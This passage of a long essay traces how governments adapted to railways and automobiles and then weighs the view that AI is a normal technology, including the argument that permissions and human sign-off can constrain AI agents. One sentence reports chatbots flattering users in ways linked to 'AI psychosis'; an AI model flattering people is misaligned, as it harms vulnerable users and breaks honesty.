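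Railways also seem to have affected who had to serve. Several states conscripted soldiers long before there were trains, but they usually let wealthier men claim exemptions or pay for a replacement. Onorato and colleagues find no link between railways and conscription in general, but they do find one with universal conscription, which didn't let men avoid service by owning property or paying. An additional 10,000 kilometres of track made universal conscription roughly ten percentage points more likely. They argue that a government able to transport and feed millions of soldiers had a reason to recruit from every class.

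Imitation probably mattered as well. Prussia had officially required universal service since 1813, and the countries it defeated may simply have copied it. Austria adopted universal conscription in 1868, two years after losing at Königgrätz, and France abolished paid replacements in 1872, soon after its own defeat.

### Politics in the layout of the lines

In *Technology and International Transformation* (2006), the political scientist Geoffrey Herrera argues that politics shaped the railway as it developed, and that the railway in turn changed relations between the great powers. He objects to treating technology as an outside force that acts on politics.

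Prussia's history supports him. In the 1830s its army feared that railways would help an invader, and the general staff wanted the state to build paved roads first. Industrialists and bankers campaigned for the railways. The resulting lines mostly radiated from Berlin, so in 1866 they delivered the army to points along some 300 miles of border. Moltke had to invade in three separate groups and hope to unite them inside Bohemia. One of them reached Königgrätz late, from the north, and struck the Austrians in the flank, which decided the battle. People later called this his "strategy of external lines", though he had adopted it partly because of where the railways ran.

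### The timetables of July 1914

As early as 1841, Prussia's war minister, Hermann von Boyen, worried that railway timetables would tie the country's war plans to an inflexible, automatic system. In *War by Time-Table* (1969), the historian A. J. P. Taylor argued that this was more or less what happened in 1914. In his view, no great power had set out to start a general war that summer, but each had a mobilisation plan that its staff could not change at short notice and did not dare to start later than its rivals. Once one power began to mobilise, the others felt they had to follow.

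Some evidence supports Taylor. Tsar Nicholas II of Russia hoped to mobilise against Austria-Hungary alone, but his generals warned that a partial mobilisation would disrupt a full one. He approved full mobilisation on 29 July, cancelled it that evening and gave in the next day. On 1 August the German emperor, Wilhelm II, heard that Britain might keep France out of the war. He told his chief of staff, a nephew of the Moltke who had beaten Austria, to send the whole army east against Russia. The younger Moltke answered that improvising the movement of so many men was impossible.

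Taylor's critics, including Marc Trachtenberg in *The Meaning of Mobilization in 1914* (1990), reply that the leaders chose war knowingly. Ministers in Russia and Germany understood that Russian mobilisation would very probably lead to war, and the tsar hesitated because he understood it too. Mobilisation did not have to mean immediate fighting. Russian and French troops could have waited behind their borders while diplomats talked. German troops could not, because the general staff had written a plan that required them to seize the Belgian city of Liège within days. The staff also had an alternative plan for sending most of the army east, but stopped updating it in 1913. After the war, a former head of the staff's railway section wrote a book to show that the army could have turned east.

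The critics have the better argument, although Taylor is right that by 1 August the German government had very little room to change course. Railways made it hard to improvise, so the important choices came earlier, when officers drew up the plans. Few politicians took part, and the German chancellor apparently learned of the planned attack on Liège only at the end of July. With the same trains, a government that had insisted on keeping a second plan would have had a real choice in 1914. The timetables also depended on railway workers, who could refuse to run the trains.

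### Inspectors and schools

Railways carried civil servants as well as soldiers. The sociologist Michael Mann calls a state's ability to reach into society and carry out its decisions there "infrastructural power." Lindvall notes that Mann traced its growth partly to better transport and communication. Lindvall also cites the economist John Hicks, who remarked in 1969 that it would be technically easier for London to govern New Zealand than it had been to govern Scotland in the eighteenth century.

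Such observations are plausible, but they don't show that railways caused the change. Towns with stations usually grew richer, and richer towns might have built better schools without the state's help. But Cermeño, Enflo and Lindvall found that in Sweden a local station did little for schools unless the school inspector's home district had one too, which prosperity can't easily explain. Inspectors had plenty to change, because many rural children had no permanent school and depended on travelling teachers, and local and church authorities often preferred to keep schooling cheap and religious.

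Where inspectors could travel by rail, more children also seem to have studied geography and history, which governments used to teach children that they belonged to a nation. This result is only suggestive, but the result for attendance at permanent schools is robust. Sweden already had inspectors and a law on public schooling before most of these lines opened. The trains made both more effective, but they would have helped a government without inspectors much less.

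### Regulating the railways

Governments found it harder to supervise the railway companies themselves. On 26 August 1871 a speeding locomotive hit a stationary train at Revere, near Boston, and killed 29 passengers. Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, a history of how American law has adapted to technology, reports that the company was liable for negligence. But an investigation found that it had broken no existing law. A court could make the company pay after people had died, but there had been no rules on how to run its trains safely.

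Massachusetts already had a body that might have written such rules. In 1869 the state had created the first expert railway commission in the United States, whose staff used the industry's own statistics and accounts to understand what the companies were doing. The commission could investigate and advise but had little power to give orders. Its best-known member, Charles Francis Adams Jr., relied mainly on publicity to make companies behave.

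Prices caused even more trouble than accidents. Railways often charged less for long journeys, where they had competitors, than for short ones, where farmers had no other way to ship their crops. Judges and legislators did not know enough about the business to decide what rate was reasonable. States couldn't solve the problem alone, because the rate a railway charged inside Illinois could ruin Iowa farmers who shipped to Chicago. In 1886 the Supreme Court ruled that states had no authority over traffic that crossed their borders.

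Congress responded in 1887 by creating the Interstate Commerce Commission, more than half a century after the first American passenger railways opened. Its five members served fixed terms, and the president could dismiss them only for cause. They could question witnesses under oath, examine companies' books and hear complaints. The commission also believed it could set future rates, but in 1897 the Supreme Court held that Congress had never clearly given it that power. By the end of the 1890s, such decisions had reduced it to what the historian Thomas McCraw called "a mere collector of data". Congress expressly gave it the power to set rates in 1906 and strengthened it again in 1910.

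The commission required railways to keep uniform accounts and file full reports, which gave the government its first national picture of the industry. A regulator can't tell whether a rate is reasonable without knowing what it costs to carry the goods, and a company that keeps its accounts in its own way can greatly distort that cost. It might, for example, count the price of a new line as a running expense, appear to be barely breaking even and ask for higher rates. If every company has to record the same items under the same headings, the regulator can compare railways and ask why one spends twice as much as another to move a ton of wheat. In 1912 the Supreme Court upheld the commission's power to require these accounts and reports.

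The commission now understood the railways better than the people who were supposed to supervise it. Judges could not check its economic analysis, and in 1913 the Supreme Court settled for asking whether the commission had followed fair procedures and had enough evidence on record. Legislators met too rarely to correct its mistakes. Shippers who thought a rate was wrong could not vote the commissioners out.

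## The automobile: mobile crime, policing and road safety

The car, unlike the railway and the telegraph, had no central operator. Its driver chose the route and the time, and could leave without anyone's help. Trains ran on fixed lines to a published timetable, and telegrams passed through clerks who could read or stop them. A government could control either by giving orders to the company or ministry in charge.

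Prifogle explains in *Review of Policing the Open Road* that Americans used to measure a journey by time instead of miles. A town twenty miles away on a direct railway line might take a few hours to reach, while one fifteen miles away with no direct line could take much longer. Cars made travel time depend mostly on distance. Herbert Hoover, then the US commerce secretary, said in 1924 that distance had been "folded up into a pocket piece".

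This independence made drivers hard to investigate. Maclin (2019), in *Cops and Cars*, gives the example of the Mann Act of 1910, which made it a federal crime to take women across state lines for prostitution. Federal agents found the law harder to enforce against people who travelled by car than against those who took the train, because it was harder to find suspects and to retrace their journeys to interview witnesses.

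Governments tried to make up for the lack of railway staff by requiring number plates, registration and licences. Paris required number plates from 1893. In Britain, the Motor Car Act of 1903 made owners register their cars and drivers carry a licence, which they could get without passing a test. A number plate helped the police find a car's owner, but it was much less useful if the driver had stolen the car.

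### Getaway cars

On 21 December 1911, members of an anarchist gang shot a bank's collection clerk in the rue Ordener in Paris, took his bags and escaped by car. It was probably the first motorised robbery. Newspapers named the gang after Jules Bonnot, who was, according to H-France, a mechanic known for skilful driving. The gang stole luxury cars at a time when few people could afford any car, and the police had no comparable cars.

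According to an account on the Marxists Internet Archive, the police sent vague descriptions of the robbers to every police station in Paris and London, and the bank offered a reward of 12,500 francs. People soon reported seeing the bandits in widely separated places at the same time. On 25 March 1912 the gang killed a driver south of Paris, took his car to Chantilly, north of the city, and shot dead two cashiers at another branch of the same bank. The bank then offered 100,000 francs, and politicians gave the police another 800,000.

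The police could catch the gang without outrunning it, because its members relied on other anarchists to hide them. Detectives therefore searched anarchists' homes. In April, United Press Association's *The French Motor Bandits* reported that Bonnot had shot dead the deputy chief detective, Jouin, during one of these searches at Ivry, just outside Paris. Bonnot escaped, but a few days later the police, helped by the Republican Guard, surrounded him in a house at Choisy-le-Roi and killed him. The guard, a military force stationed in the capital, had hundreds of horses and, since 1907, bicycles, as Lopez (2024) notes in *Omnipresence de la garde republicaine a la Belle Epoque*. Within five months of the first robbery, the authorities had killed or arrested the gang's leading members.

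American robbers also benefited from the country's thousands of separate police departments. In her essay for Cato Unbound's *About this Issue*, the legal historian Sarah Seo explains that officers could not follow suspects out of their jurisdiction. A robber who reached the county line could therefore escape even an officer with a faster car. Courts began to accept "hot pursuit" across such boundaries only in 1934.

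### Police forces that could follow

France had started to deal with this problem before the Bonnot gang existed. On 30 December 1907, the government created twelve regional mobile brigades (López, 2023). They investigated serious crimes across whole regions, whereas town police had to stop at the town limits. People called them the Tiger's brigades, after the nickname of the prime minister, Georges Clemenceau. Criminals could already leave town by train, so the boundary problem was older than the getaway car.

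In the United States, Congress used its power over interstate commerce to pass the National Motor Vehicle Theft Act of 1919, which made it a federal crime to take a stolen car across a state line. A court later sentenced William McBoyle to three years in prison under the act for having a stolen aeroplane moved from Illinois to Oklahoma. In 1931 the Supreme Court unanimously overturned his conviction because the act, which Congress had written with cars in mind, did not cover aeroplanes in its definition of a "vehicle".

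The 1919 law was also useful against criminals who weren't mainly car thieves. In March 1934 the bank robber John Dillinger escaped from a jail in Indiana in the sheriff's car and drove it to Chicago. Neither robbing a bank nor breaking out of a county jail was a federal crime, but taking a stolen car into Illinois was. Federal agents joined the hunt for Dillinger and shot and killed him that July.

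By then Congress had passed a series of wider crime laws. They made it a federal offence to rob many kinds of bank, to cross state lines to avoid prosecution for certain serious crimes, or to carry valuable stolen goods of any kind across state lines. Congress also gave agents of the Bureau of Investigation, which became the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) the following year, general authority to carry guns and make arrests. Cars were only one reason for the bureau's growth. Kidnappings and public fascination with gangsters also helped persuade Congress that local police could not cope.

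Before radio, police headquarters could telephone a distant station faster than any robber could drive there, but had no quick way to reach officers already on the road. In 1928 Detroit's police began regular broadcasts to patrol cars, which at first could receive messages but not answer them. With cars and radios, police could match a robber's speed and send officers ahead to block his route.

American police forces grew more because of traffic than because of robbers. Seo points out that towns were reluctant to pay for more officers to chase criminals who might not be their responsibility. Banks and wealthy people hired private detectives, and insurance companies led the fight against car theft. Traffic did more to change councils' minds, because it killed people and blocked streets in every town, and no private detective would deal with it. Only five states had any form of state police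 in 1905. By the end of the 1930s almost every state had a force, mainly to enforce traffic laws, and officers soon found that they could look for stolen cars and illegal alcohol at the same time.

### Searches without a warrant

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution protects people's "persons, houses, papers, and effects" against unreasonable searches and seizures. Until the early twentieth century, the police usually needed a warrant from a judge to search any of these, and a car seems to be an "effect". Whether the police needed a warrant to search a car became an urgent question during Prohibition, the national ban on alcohol that began in 1920, because smugglers used cars. In 1924, one lawyer suggested that the Supreme Court admit that the ban and the Fourth Amendment were incompatible.

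The U.S. Supreme Court settled the matter in favour of the police in *Carroll v. United States* (1925). In September 1921, federal agents in Grand Rapids, Michigan, posed as buyers and agreed to pay George Carroll, John Kiro and another man $130 a case for whiskey. The men never delivered it, but the agents noted their Oldsmobile's number plate. A week later the agents saw the car heading towards Detroit, a centre of smuggling from Canada, and followed it halfway there before losing it. In December they happened to meet it coming back from Detroit. Without a warrant, they stopped it, tore open the seats and found 68 bottles of whiskey and gin.

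The Court upheld the search because a car, unlike a house, "can be quickly moved out of the locality or jurisdiction" while an officer seeks a warrant. The judges treated this distinction as an old one, citing a 1789 law that let customs officers search ships without a warrant but required one for houses, and later laws that extended the power to wagons and other vehicles. An officer still needed probable cause, meaning a reasonable belief, based on facts known to him, that the car contained illegal goods. The Court said it would be "intolerable and unreasonable" to stop every car on the chance of finding alcohol.

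That limit was weak in practice, because the officer on the road now made the decision a judge would previously have made. A court reviewed it only afterwards, and usually only if the officer had found something. Seo notes that judges were reluctant to rule for defendants who were plainly guilty. People searched for no good reason seldom had a case to bring.

Maclin argues that the technology did not make this outcome inevitable. Decades later, several justices still thought cars should receive the same protection as other effects, though they never won a majority. He also warns that the reasoning that now allows officers to search suitcases in cars without a warrant would, if applied consistently, let them search computers and phones there too.

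### Did the car widen police discretion?

In *The New Public*, Seo traces the growth of police discretion to the need to govern a society of drivers, an argument she develops in her book *Policing the Open Road* (2019). Before cars, police forces were small and dealt mostly with people such as vagrants and drunks. By 1926 a majority of American families owned a car, and practically all of them broke traffic laws. The police could not punish everybody and were wary of offending respectable citizens, so training manuals told officers to use their judgement about whether to ignore an offence, give a warning, write a ticket or make an arrest. South Dakota even called its highway force the "Courtesy Patrol" until 1937.

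Officers who could choose when to be lenient could also treat some drivers more harshly than others. In 1932 a grand jury in Los Angeles County asked the police to be courteous to "the average citizen" but not to dangerous criminals, which left officers to decide who was which. From the 1980s, federal drug agents taught state patrols to use minor traffic offences as an excuse to look for drugs, and the police disproportionately stopped racial minorities.

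The Supreme Court approved this tactic in *Whren v. United States* (1996). Officers in Washington, D.C., became suspicious of two young black men whose car waited at a stop sign for more than 20 seconds. When it turned without signalling and drove off fast, they stopped it and found crack cocaine. The officers belonged to a vice squad whose rules barred them from enforcing traffic law unless a violation put people in immediate danger. The Court held unanimously that their motive did not matter, because the driver had broken a traffic law.

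Seo's critics mostly accept her account of the courts but doubt that the car changed policing as much as she says. Ristroph (2020), in *What Is Remembered*, calls her argument a story of "automobile exceptionalism". Ristroph points out that Seo's book barely covers the nineteenth century, though historians of that period describe many of the same conditions, including rules so extensive that most people broke them and officers who enforced them selectively by race and class. A review on the history site Bunk adds that American police controlled the movements of African Americans and immigrants long before there were cars. On this view, the car's main effect was to bring police discretion before the Supreme Court for the first time.

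Lars Trautman makes a narrower objection in Cato Unbound's *Reaching the Same Destination on Foot* (2019). He thinks the police would probably have gained similar powers without the car, only more slowly. He agrees that cars gave them an unusual combination of powers, since a traffic officer enforces minor rules and serious criminal law at the same stop, while nobody expects a health inspector who finds a body in a restaurant to investigate the murder. But the Supreme Court also widened police discretion over pedestrians when it ruled in *Terry v. Ohio* (1968) that officers could stop and frisk people on reasonable suspicion, a lower standard than probable cause.

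This may be true, but *Terry* is not good evidence for it because, as Prifogle notes, the Court relied on *Carroll* in deciding *Terry*. Ristroph's stronger objection is that arbitrary stops were nothing new for many poor and black Americans. But regular police contact with the middle class does seem to have been new. Registered passenger cars in the United States rose from under half a million in 1910 to nearly 18 million by 1925, so judges could no longer treat police stops as something that happened only to other people. They mostly responded by giving officers more discretion rather than limiting it, partly because they expected officers to treat people like the judges themselves politely.

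### Car bombs

Vehicles also gave small groups a way to deliver a large bomb. On 16 September 1920 a bomb in a horse-drawn wagon killed more than thirty people on Wall Street in New York. Investigators suspected anarchists but never convicted anyone. Mike Davis's *Buda's Wagon* (2007) treats this attack as the forerunner of the car bomb, which could carry more explosive, arrive faster and stand in almost any street without attracting notice. On 21 July 1972 the Provisional Irish Republican Army (IRA), which was fighting to end British rule in Northern Ireland, set off about twenty bombs in Belfast in little more than an hour, many of them in vehicles, and killed nine people. In 1995 an American used a bomb in a rented truck to kill 168 people at a federal building in Oklahoma City.

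Governments responded to vehicle bombs by restricting some explosive ingredients and protecting likely targets. In Northern Ireland, the authorities fenced off the centre of Belfast, searched people at the gates and banned drivers from leaving cars unattended in certain streets. After IRA truck bombs in London's financial district in 1992 and 1993, the police closed many of the roads into it and watched the rest. The US government closed the street in front of the White House to traffic and set minimum distances between new federal buildings and the road. No government restricted who could own a car or rent a truck. Such a rule would have burdened millions of drivers, and bombers could still have stolen vehicles.

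Distance is effective because a blast weakens quickly as it spreads, but it costs money and protects only the places that have it. A bomb that killed 241 American servicemen in Beirut in 1983 led the United States to adopt stricter standards for its embassies, including a 100-foot gap between new buildings and the street. Its older embassy in Nairobi still stood close to the road more than a decade later, when al-Qaeda attacked it with a truck bomb in 1998. The attack killed more than 200 people, most of them Kenyans.

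### Red flags and speed limits

Car accidents killed far more people than robbers or bombers did. Britain's Parliament wrote its "red flag" laws for steam traction engines, heavy machines that might frighten horses as they travelled between farms. The laws made a man walk in front with a red flag, but Parliament dropped that requirement in 1878, several years before Karl Benz built his first petrol car. The investor Marc Andreessen has compared resistance to AI to these laws, which many people believe held back the car. The economist John Quiggin shows on Crooked Timber that this belief is largely wrong.

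The story has some basis, since someone still had to walk ahead of the vehicle until 1896. But England then had at most a few dozen cars, and their wealthy owners and manufacturers formed a small but powerful lobby that hastened the laws' repeal. The laws may have discouraged British engineers from building steam carriages in earlier decades, but they can't have delayed the car much.

Parliament replaced them with a limit of 14 miles an hour, which it raised to 20 in the act of 1903. As cars spread among the upper class, drivers largely ignored the limit, and from 1931 Britain had no general speed limit for cars. Supporters of the change argued that a limit nobody obeyed only taught people to disregard the law. Quiggin calls the result "motoring anarchy", which exaggerates a little, because the same reform made drivers carry insurance and kept dangerous driving a crime.

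In 1934 cars killed more than 7,000 people in Britain. About 70 percent of them were pedestrians or cyclists, and barely a tenth of households owned a car. Most of the victims therefore bore the risks of driving without getting much of the benefit. Campaigners had founded the Pedestrians' Association in 1929, and within a few years Parliament gave way, limiting drivers to 30 miles an hour in built-up areas from 1935. This time the police enforced the limit, using unmarked cars and fixed equipment for measuring speed. In the first calendar year, courts issued more than 75,000 speeding fines, and road deaths fell by more than 10 percent.

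The speed limit probably accounts for some of the improvement, but not necessarily all of it, because new drivers had to pass a test from the same year and towns were marking pedestrian crossings. The improvement didn't last. Britain recorded nearly 8,000 road deaths in 1966, its worst peacetime year, though there was far more traffic by then. The long decline in deaths came afterwards, with drink-driving limits, seat belts, safer cars and roads, and better emergency medicine.

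### Standards for the car itself

For half a century, American road safety policy concentrated on the driver. Carmakers encouraged this, pointing out that most crashes involved a driver's mistake. Critics replied that people would always make mistakes, but manufacturers could change the rigid steering columns and metal dashboards that killed many people thrown against them in a crash. Ralph Nader made this case to a wide audience in *Unsafe at Any Speed* (1965). General Motors hired private detectives to investigate him, and its president had to apologise at a Senate hearing in March 1966. Six months later, Congress passed a law that let the federal government set safety standards for every new car. The first standards, which took effect in 1968, required seat belts and steering columns that gave way in a crash.

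This approach had a practical advantage over policing drivers. A few companies made nearly all American cars, so the government could improve millions of vehicles by regulating those companies, without stopping anyone on the road. But old cars stayed in use for years, and the first seat belts protected only people who chose to wear them. Victoria, in Australia, made wearing them compulsory in 1970, and Quiggin reports that road deaths there fell by 13 percent in a year.

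Economists have questioned how much the American standards achieved. Sam Peltzman argued in *The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation* (1975) that drivers who felt safer took more risks, and that additional pedestrian deaths offset the lives saved inside cars. Later researchers have mostly found a much smaller offsetting effect. In 2015 the federal road safety agency estimated that safety equipment had saved about 600,000 lives since 1960, more than half through seat belts. That figure overstates the effect of regulation, because some of the equipment would have been sold without a law.

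The death rate had also been falling long before the standards. The United States had about 24 road deaths per 100 million miles driven in 1921 and about 5.5 in 1966. Better roads, more experienced drivers and better medical care presumably explain much of that fall. The rate has since dropped to a little over one.

| Country and starting year | Deaths that year | Recent deaths per year | Fall in deaths per distance driven |
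|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, 1934 | Over 7,000 | Under 2,000 | About 99% |
| United States, 1966 | About 51,000 | About 40,000 | Over 75% |
| Australia, 1970 | Nearly 4,000 | Just over 1,300 | 90% |

The percentages start from different years, so they can't be used to rank the countries. But people in all three drive much more than they used to, and fewer of them die on the roads. Governments achieved this by adding rules over several decades, often after many people had died, without first deciding how dangerous a car was allowed to be. The work is unfinished. Quiggin notes that progress in Australia has stalled, mainly because buyers have moved to larger vehicles, which Australian rules favour.

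## The case that AI is a powerful technology of a familiar kind

People who hold the normal-technology view expect governments to adapt to AI gradually, much as they did to the car. The best-known statement of the view is *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. That September they published a follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, because many readers had misunderstood what they meant by "normal".

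### What "normal" means

Narayanan and Kapoor count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so a normal technology in their sense can transform most of the economy. They see AI as a tool that people can and should keep under control, and they think doing so requires neither drastic policies nor technical breakthroughs. They object to treating AI as something like a separate species that will shape its own future.

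A "normal" technology can still have unpredictable effects. Cars and social media had effects that nobody could have worked out from the technology alone. Few people foresaw that chatbots would become companions, or that their tendency to flatter users would contribute to what some call "AI psychosis". Conversely, Narayanan and Kapoor thought in September 2025 that AI had not been used to manipulate elections in the way many had warned it soon would be. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo's 2021 predictions about AI in 2026 were strikingly accurate about the technology but, as he later conceded, mostly wrong about its effects on society. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments should prepare to respond quickly to surprises instead of trying to prevent every harm in advance.

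Narayanan and Kapoor's central claim is that AI brings benefits and harms when people use it, which may be long after a laboratory develops it. Companies, professions, courts and legislators can influence what happens in between. They admit that this is almost a truism to anyone who already agrees, but some people reject it. In *AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo and others published two weeks before their essay, AI systems far more capable than people arrive within about two years and transform the world soon afterwards.

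### From a method to a changed society

Narayanan and Kapoor divide the path from invention to social change into four stages. Researchers develop a method, companies build products with it, some people adopt them early, and finally organisations and laws adapt. In slides also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan gives an example of each stage and a way to measure progress in it.

| Stage | Example | Measure of progress | What slows it |
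|---|---|---|---|
| Methods | Large language models, which learn to write from huge amounts of text | Standard tests (benchmarks) | Researchers crowd into the same ideas; AI needs experience of real use |
| Products | A program that helps people write code | Trials of how much the product helps its users | Impressive abilities that aren't yet reliable |
| Early adoption | Individuals making simple apps with AI | Surveys | Time to learn; safety concerns |
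| Adaptation | Software made to suit one person | Economic statistics | Changes to organisations, laws and norms |

Success at one stage can be a poor guide to the next. An AI system can pass the bar exam, but most of a lawyer's work is unlike answering exam questions. *Lab vs. Life*, a commentary on the essay, describes this as a general problem, because the tasks that are easiest to test are often the least like professional work. A system that usually cites real cases would do well on a test, but a lawyer who uses it still has to check every citation.

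Slow adoption can also slow the development of AI methods. Self-driving cars took decades partly because they had to learn from driving on roads, and developers couldn't safely put many of them on roads until they had learned more. Narayanan expects this problem to become more common as developers run out of new internet text for training AI.

Even when AI performs a task well, the job that includes it may survive. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years. Narayanan cites projections that the profession will keep growing for decades. No one seems to have explained this by identifying something that radiologists do better than AI, so he suggests that a job may be more than a bundle of tasks.

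Adaptation is the hardest stage to predict because it often requires many people to change together. Air traffic control still uses technology from the middle of the twentieth century, although everyone involved can see the harm caused by the delay. Companies can now release a new AI system to hundreds of millions of people at once, but Narayanan and Kapoor warn against confusing access with use. Almost a year after ChatGPT first offered models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1 percent of its users chose them on a given day.

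They do accept that there is a good reason AI feels faster than earlier technologies. People who came to the internet in the 1990s had years to get used to it while computers were expensive and connections slow. With AI, people have to decide whether to use each new ability as soon as they hear about it.

### How factories electrified

The electrification of factories is the standard example of slow adaptation. The political scientists Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe note in *Engines of Power* (2021) that the first industrial dynamos appeared in the 1870s, but electricity did not have its full effect on manufacturing productivity until the 1920s.

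In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned long iron shafts under the ceiling, and leather belts connected the shafts to the machines. When factory owners first bought electric motors, they mostly kept this arrangement. *Industry & Innovation A Historical Perspective* describes a factory from about 1895 where one large motor had replaced the steam engine but the shafts and belts remained. A breakdown anywhere could still stop the whole floor. In the early 1900s, engineers began dividing factories into zones, each with a motor for its own group of machines.

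The large gains came when each machine had its own motor. *New technologies take time to reach the productivity stats*, a summary of an influential 1990 paper by the economic historian Paul David, explains that factories then no longer needed heavy overhead shafts. Architects could design lighter, single-storey buildings, and managers could arrange machines in the order materials moved through them. According to the blog (Roughly) Daily, factories also stopped generating their own power and bought it from central stations, so each machine became more independent while the factory relied on an outside supplier.

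In 1899 electric motors supplied less than 5 percent of the power that drove American factory machinery, and it took about twenty more years for them to supply half. Owners of a working steam plant had little reason to scrap it. To switch, they needed cheap power from a utility and engineers who knew how to lay out an electric factory. A better motor would not have solved these problems, which is why Narayanan and Kapoor think better AI models won't remove most of the obstacles to AI's economic effects.

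Steam power's gains were also slow to arrive. The IMF (2025) cites the economic historian Nicholas Crafts, who found that they came only after 1830 because the industries that used steam were at first too small a part of the economy to matter much. But steam and electrification may not be typical. The economist Paul Krugman accepts electrification as a good precedent and thinks others deserve equal weight. Productivity boomed after the Second World War without radically new technologies, and the computer-driven boom of the 1990s ended disappointingly early. If AI affects the economy more as computers did than as electricity did, its effects could be slow and also smaller than Narayanan and Kapoor expect.

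### Slow effects and outside limits

The essay makes one argument about the economy and another about safety. The economic argument is that AI will take decades to transform the economy because people and organisations change slowly. Earlier software has already sped up much of the work that AI now does, so the remaining delays often come from regulation or other constraints that AI can't remove. Competition can also absorb the gains. If both sides in a lawsuit can produce twice as many documents for the same money, they may do so, and the case takes as long as before.

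The safety argument is that people can limit what an AI system is able to do without first achieving alignment, which means making sure that its goals match theirs. For example, a company could let an AI agent (a system that works through a task in many steps without a person approving each one) prepare payments, while the bank refuses to send money until an employee signs. The agent would have no authority to pay, however capable it was. *Existential and/or Normal Technology* (2025), a commentary on a debate between Kapoor and Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters behind *AI 2027*, traces the disagreement to what makes a system powerful. People who fear superintelligence tend to assume that a more capable system will be more powerful, while Narayanan and Kapoor think that its power depends on what people and institutions let it do.

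A reader can accept either argument without the other. The journalist Derek Thompson agrees that AI's effects on jobs will be slow but fears that it will help people commit cyberattacks and make biological weapons. In a May 2026 reply in their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, Kapoor and Narayanan agree that slow adoption gives little protection against misuse, because a criminal doesn't have to reorganise a company before using AI. They rely instead on the offence-defence balance and on resilience, meaning stronger defences across society. Conversely, someone could expect AI to transform the economy within a few years and still think that permissions, monitoring and human approval will keep it safe.

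The economic and safety arguments are more closely linked in practice than in logic. The employee who has to sign each payment keeps the company safe but slows it down. A firm that wants to profit more from AI will be tempted to let the agent pay small bills by itself, and then larger ones. The safety argument therefore depends on firms continuing to accept some of the delay the economic argument describes, or on governments making them accept it. A legal review in Jotwell points out that the essay's argument against early safety laws doesn't extend to laws about harms that AI already causes, such as deepfakes.

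### Electricity and military power

Ding and Dafoe use the history of electricity to consider how AI could change war. They expect a general-purpose technology to affect armed forces over decades, through many small improvements and through a more productive economy that can make more and better weapons. They criticize much writing on AI and war for treating AI like a nuclear weapon or an aircraft carrier, which have fairly narrow uses.

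France used electric searchlights to expose Prussian siege works around Paris in 1870 and 1871. Other countries soon bought searchlights for their forts and ships. By 1914, about half of the British battle fleet had electrical instruments for aiming and firing a ship's guns together from one central position. Navies were using wireless to direct their ships, which let enemies listen in or jam the signal. A naval historian called several of electricity's uses on warships minor, but Ding and Dafoe reply that the improvements added up.

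Ding and Dafoe also argue that armed forces benefit most from a general-purpose technology, such as electricity, when their country has a strong civilian industry in it. Russia was the first country to use electronic countermeasures in combat, in 1904, during its war with Japan. But it had few electrical firms and engineers, and its output of electricity per person didn't reach Britain's 1910 level until 1930. Ding and Dafoe compare electricity with the submarine, which appeared in the same period and disrupted warfare at least as much but had few other uses. Russia adopted submarines early, which suggests that its forces weren't simply slow to accept new inventions.

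This contradicts the idea, which the political scientists Daniel Drezner and Michael Horowitz have both raised, that commercial technologies spread quickly and help weaker powers catch up. Ding and Dafoe's explanation is plausible, but it rests mainly on one technology and a comparison of two countries. Japan's experience also partly counts against it. Japan had a small electrical industry, but in May 1905 one of its scout ships reported the approaching Russian fleet by wireless, and the Japanese navy destroyed most of that fleet at Tsushima. A weaker industrial power may be able to use one important application well even if it can't electrify its whole navy.

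Ding extends the argument to economic power in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). He holds that countries rise mainly by spreading a general-purpose technology through their economies, and less by inventing it or leading in a few new industries. Germany led the world in chemicals before the First World War, but the United States became the leading economy by using machine tools in many industries, helped by a large supply of ordinary mechanical engineers. In the 1980s many people expected Japan to overtake the United States because it led in consumer electronics and memory chips, but American firms used computers more widely.

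If Ding is right, a government should worry less about whether a rival has the best AI model and more about whether its own hospitals, factories and army have people who can use a good one. France's defeat in 1870, despite its good railways, gives this view some support. But the United States also had a huge domestic market and abundant resources, so it is hard to tell how much of its rise came from spreading technology well. Ding's advice would also be less useful if the first country to build a more advanced AI system could seriously damage the others before they could adopt it.

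### AI beside markets and bureaucracies

Some social scientists argue that societies had ways of doing mental work on a large scale long before computers. They are responding to people who think AI differs in kind, who often say that earlier machines replaced muscle, while AI does mental work. The social scientists draw on Herbert Simon, who helped found AI research and also studied how organisations make decisions. Simon argued that people can't take in all the complexity around them, so they settle for decisions that are good enough and build institutions that simplify the world for them.

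A market reduces everything that affects the supply of wheat, from the weather to the cost of shipping, to a price that a baker can act on without knowing the causes. Bureaucracies similarly reduce complex information to forms and statistics, as the Interstate Commerce Commission did with its uniform railway accounts.

On this view, a large language model is a new tool of the same sort. It reduces an enormous amount of writing to statistical patterns that people can use by asking in ordinary language. These social scientists call AI a social technology because, like a market, it connects people who never meet. Someone who asks a model for advice draws on the work of everyone who wrote its training text, usually without knowing who they were.

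The comparison also suggests how AI will fail. A tax form works for most households but causes trouble for those with unusual circumstances. Similarly, developers who train a statistical model to do well on average accept worse results in rare cases, and the model may give no sign that a case is rare. A government that replaced officials with AI would still make mistakes about unusual people, though perhaps different ones, and it might have fewer staff to notice them.

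This is a good answer to the claim that nothing before AI processed information outside a human head, but a less convincing one to the claim that AI can replace the people inside these institutions. A baker can learn from the price that wheat is scarce, but still has to decide what to do about it. The railway commission needed clerks to read the accounts and commissioners to judge whether a rate was reasonable, whereas a language model can read the accounts and draft the decision. Markets and bureaucracies are also not very reassuring precedents, since both have enriched or protected many people while treating others with great indifference.

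### Objections and replies

Some critics think the name is misleading. *Is AI as Normal Technology a Misnomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that Narayanan himself has described a future in which chief executives could leave most big decisions to AI. Narayanan and Kapoor say that "AI as Technology" might have been a better title but would not have made clear what they were arguing against.

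A more serious complaint than the one about the name is that the view may be impossible to disprove, because it is compatible with enormous and unpredictable effects. Narayanan and Kapoor do make some testable predictions, for example that AI won't do meaningfully better than teams of trained people at forecasting events such as elections. They also plan to turn their Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which compares AI agents, into an early-warning system for abilities that could have large effects in the real world. They say that agents with such abilities would challenge their claims about outside barriers much more than any benchmark score has.

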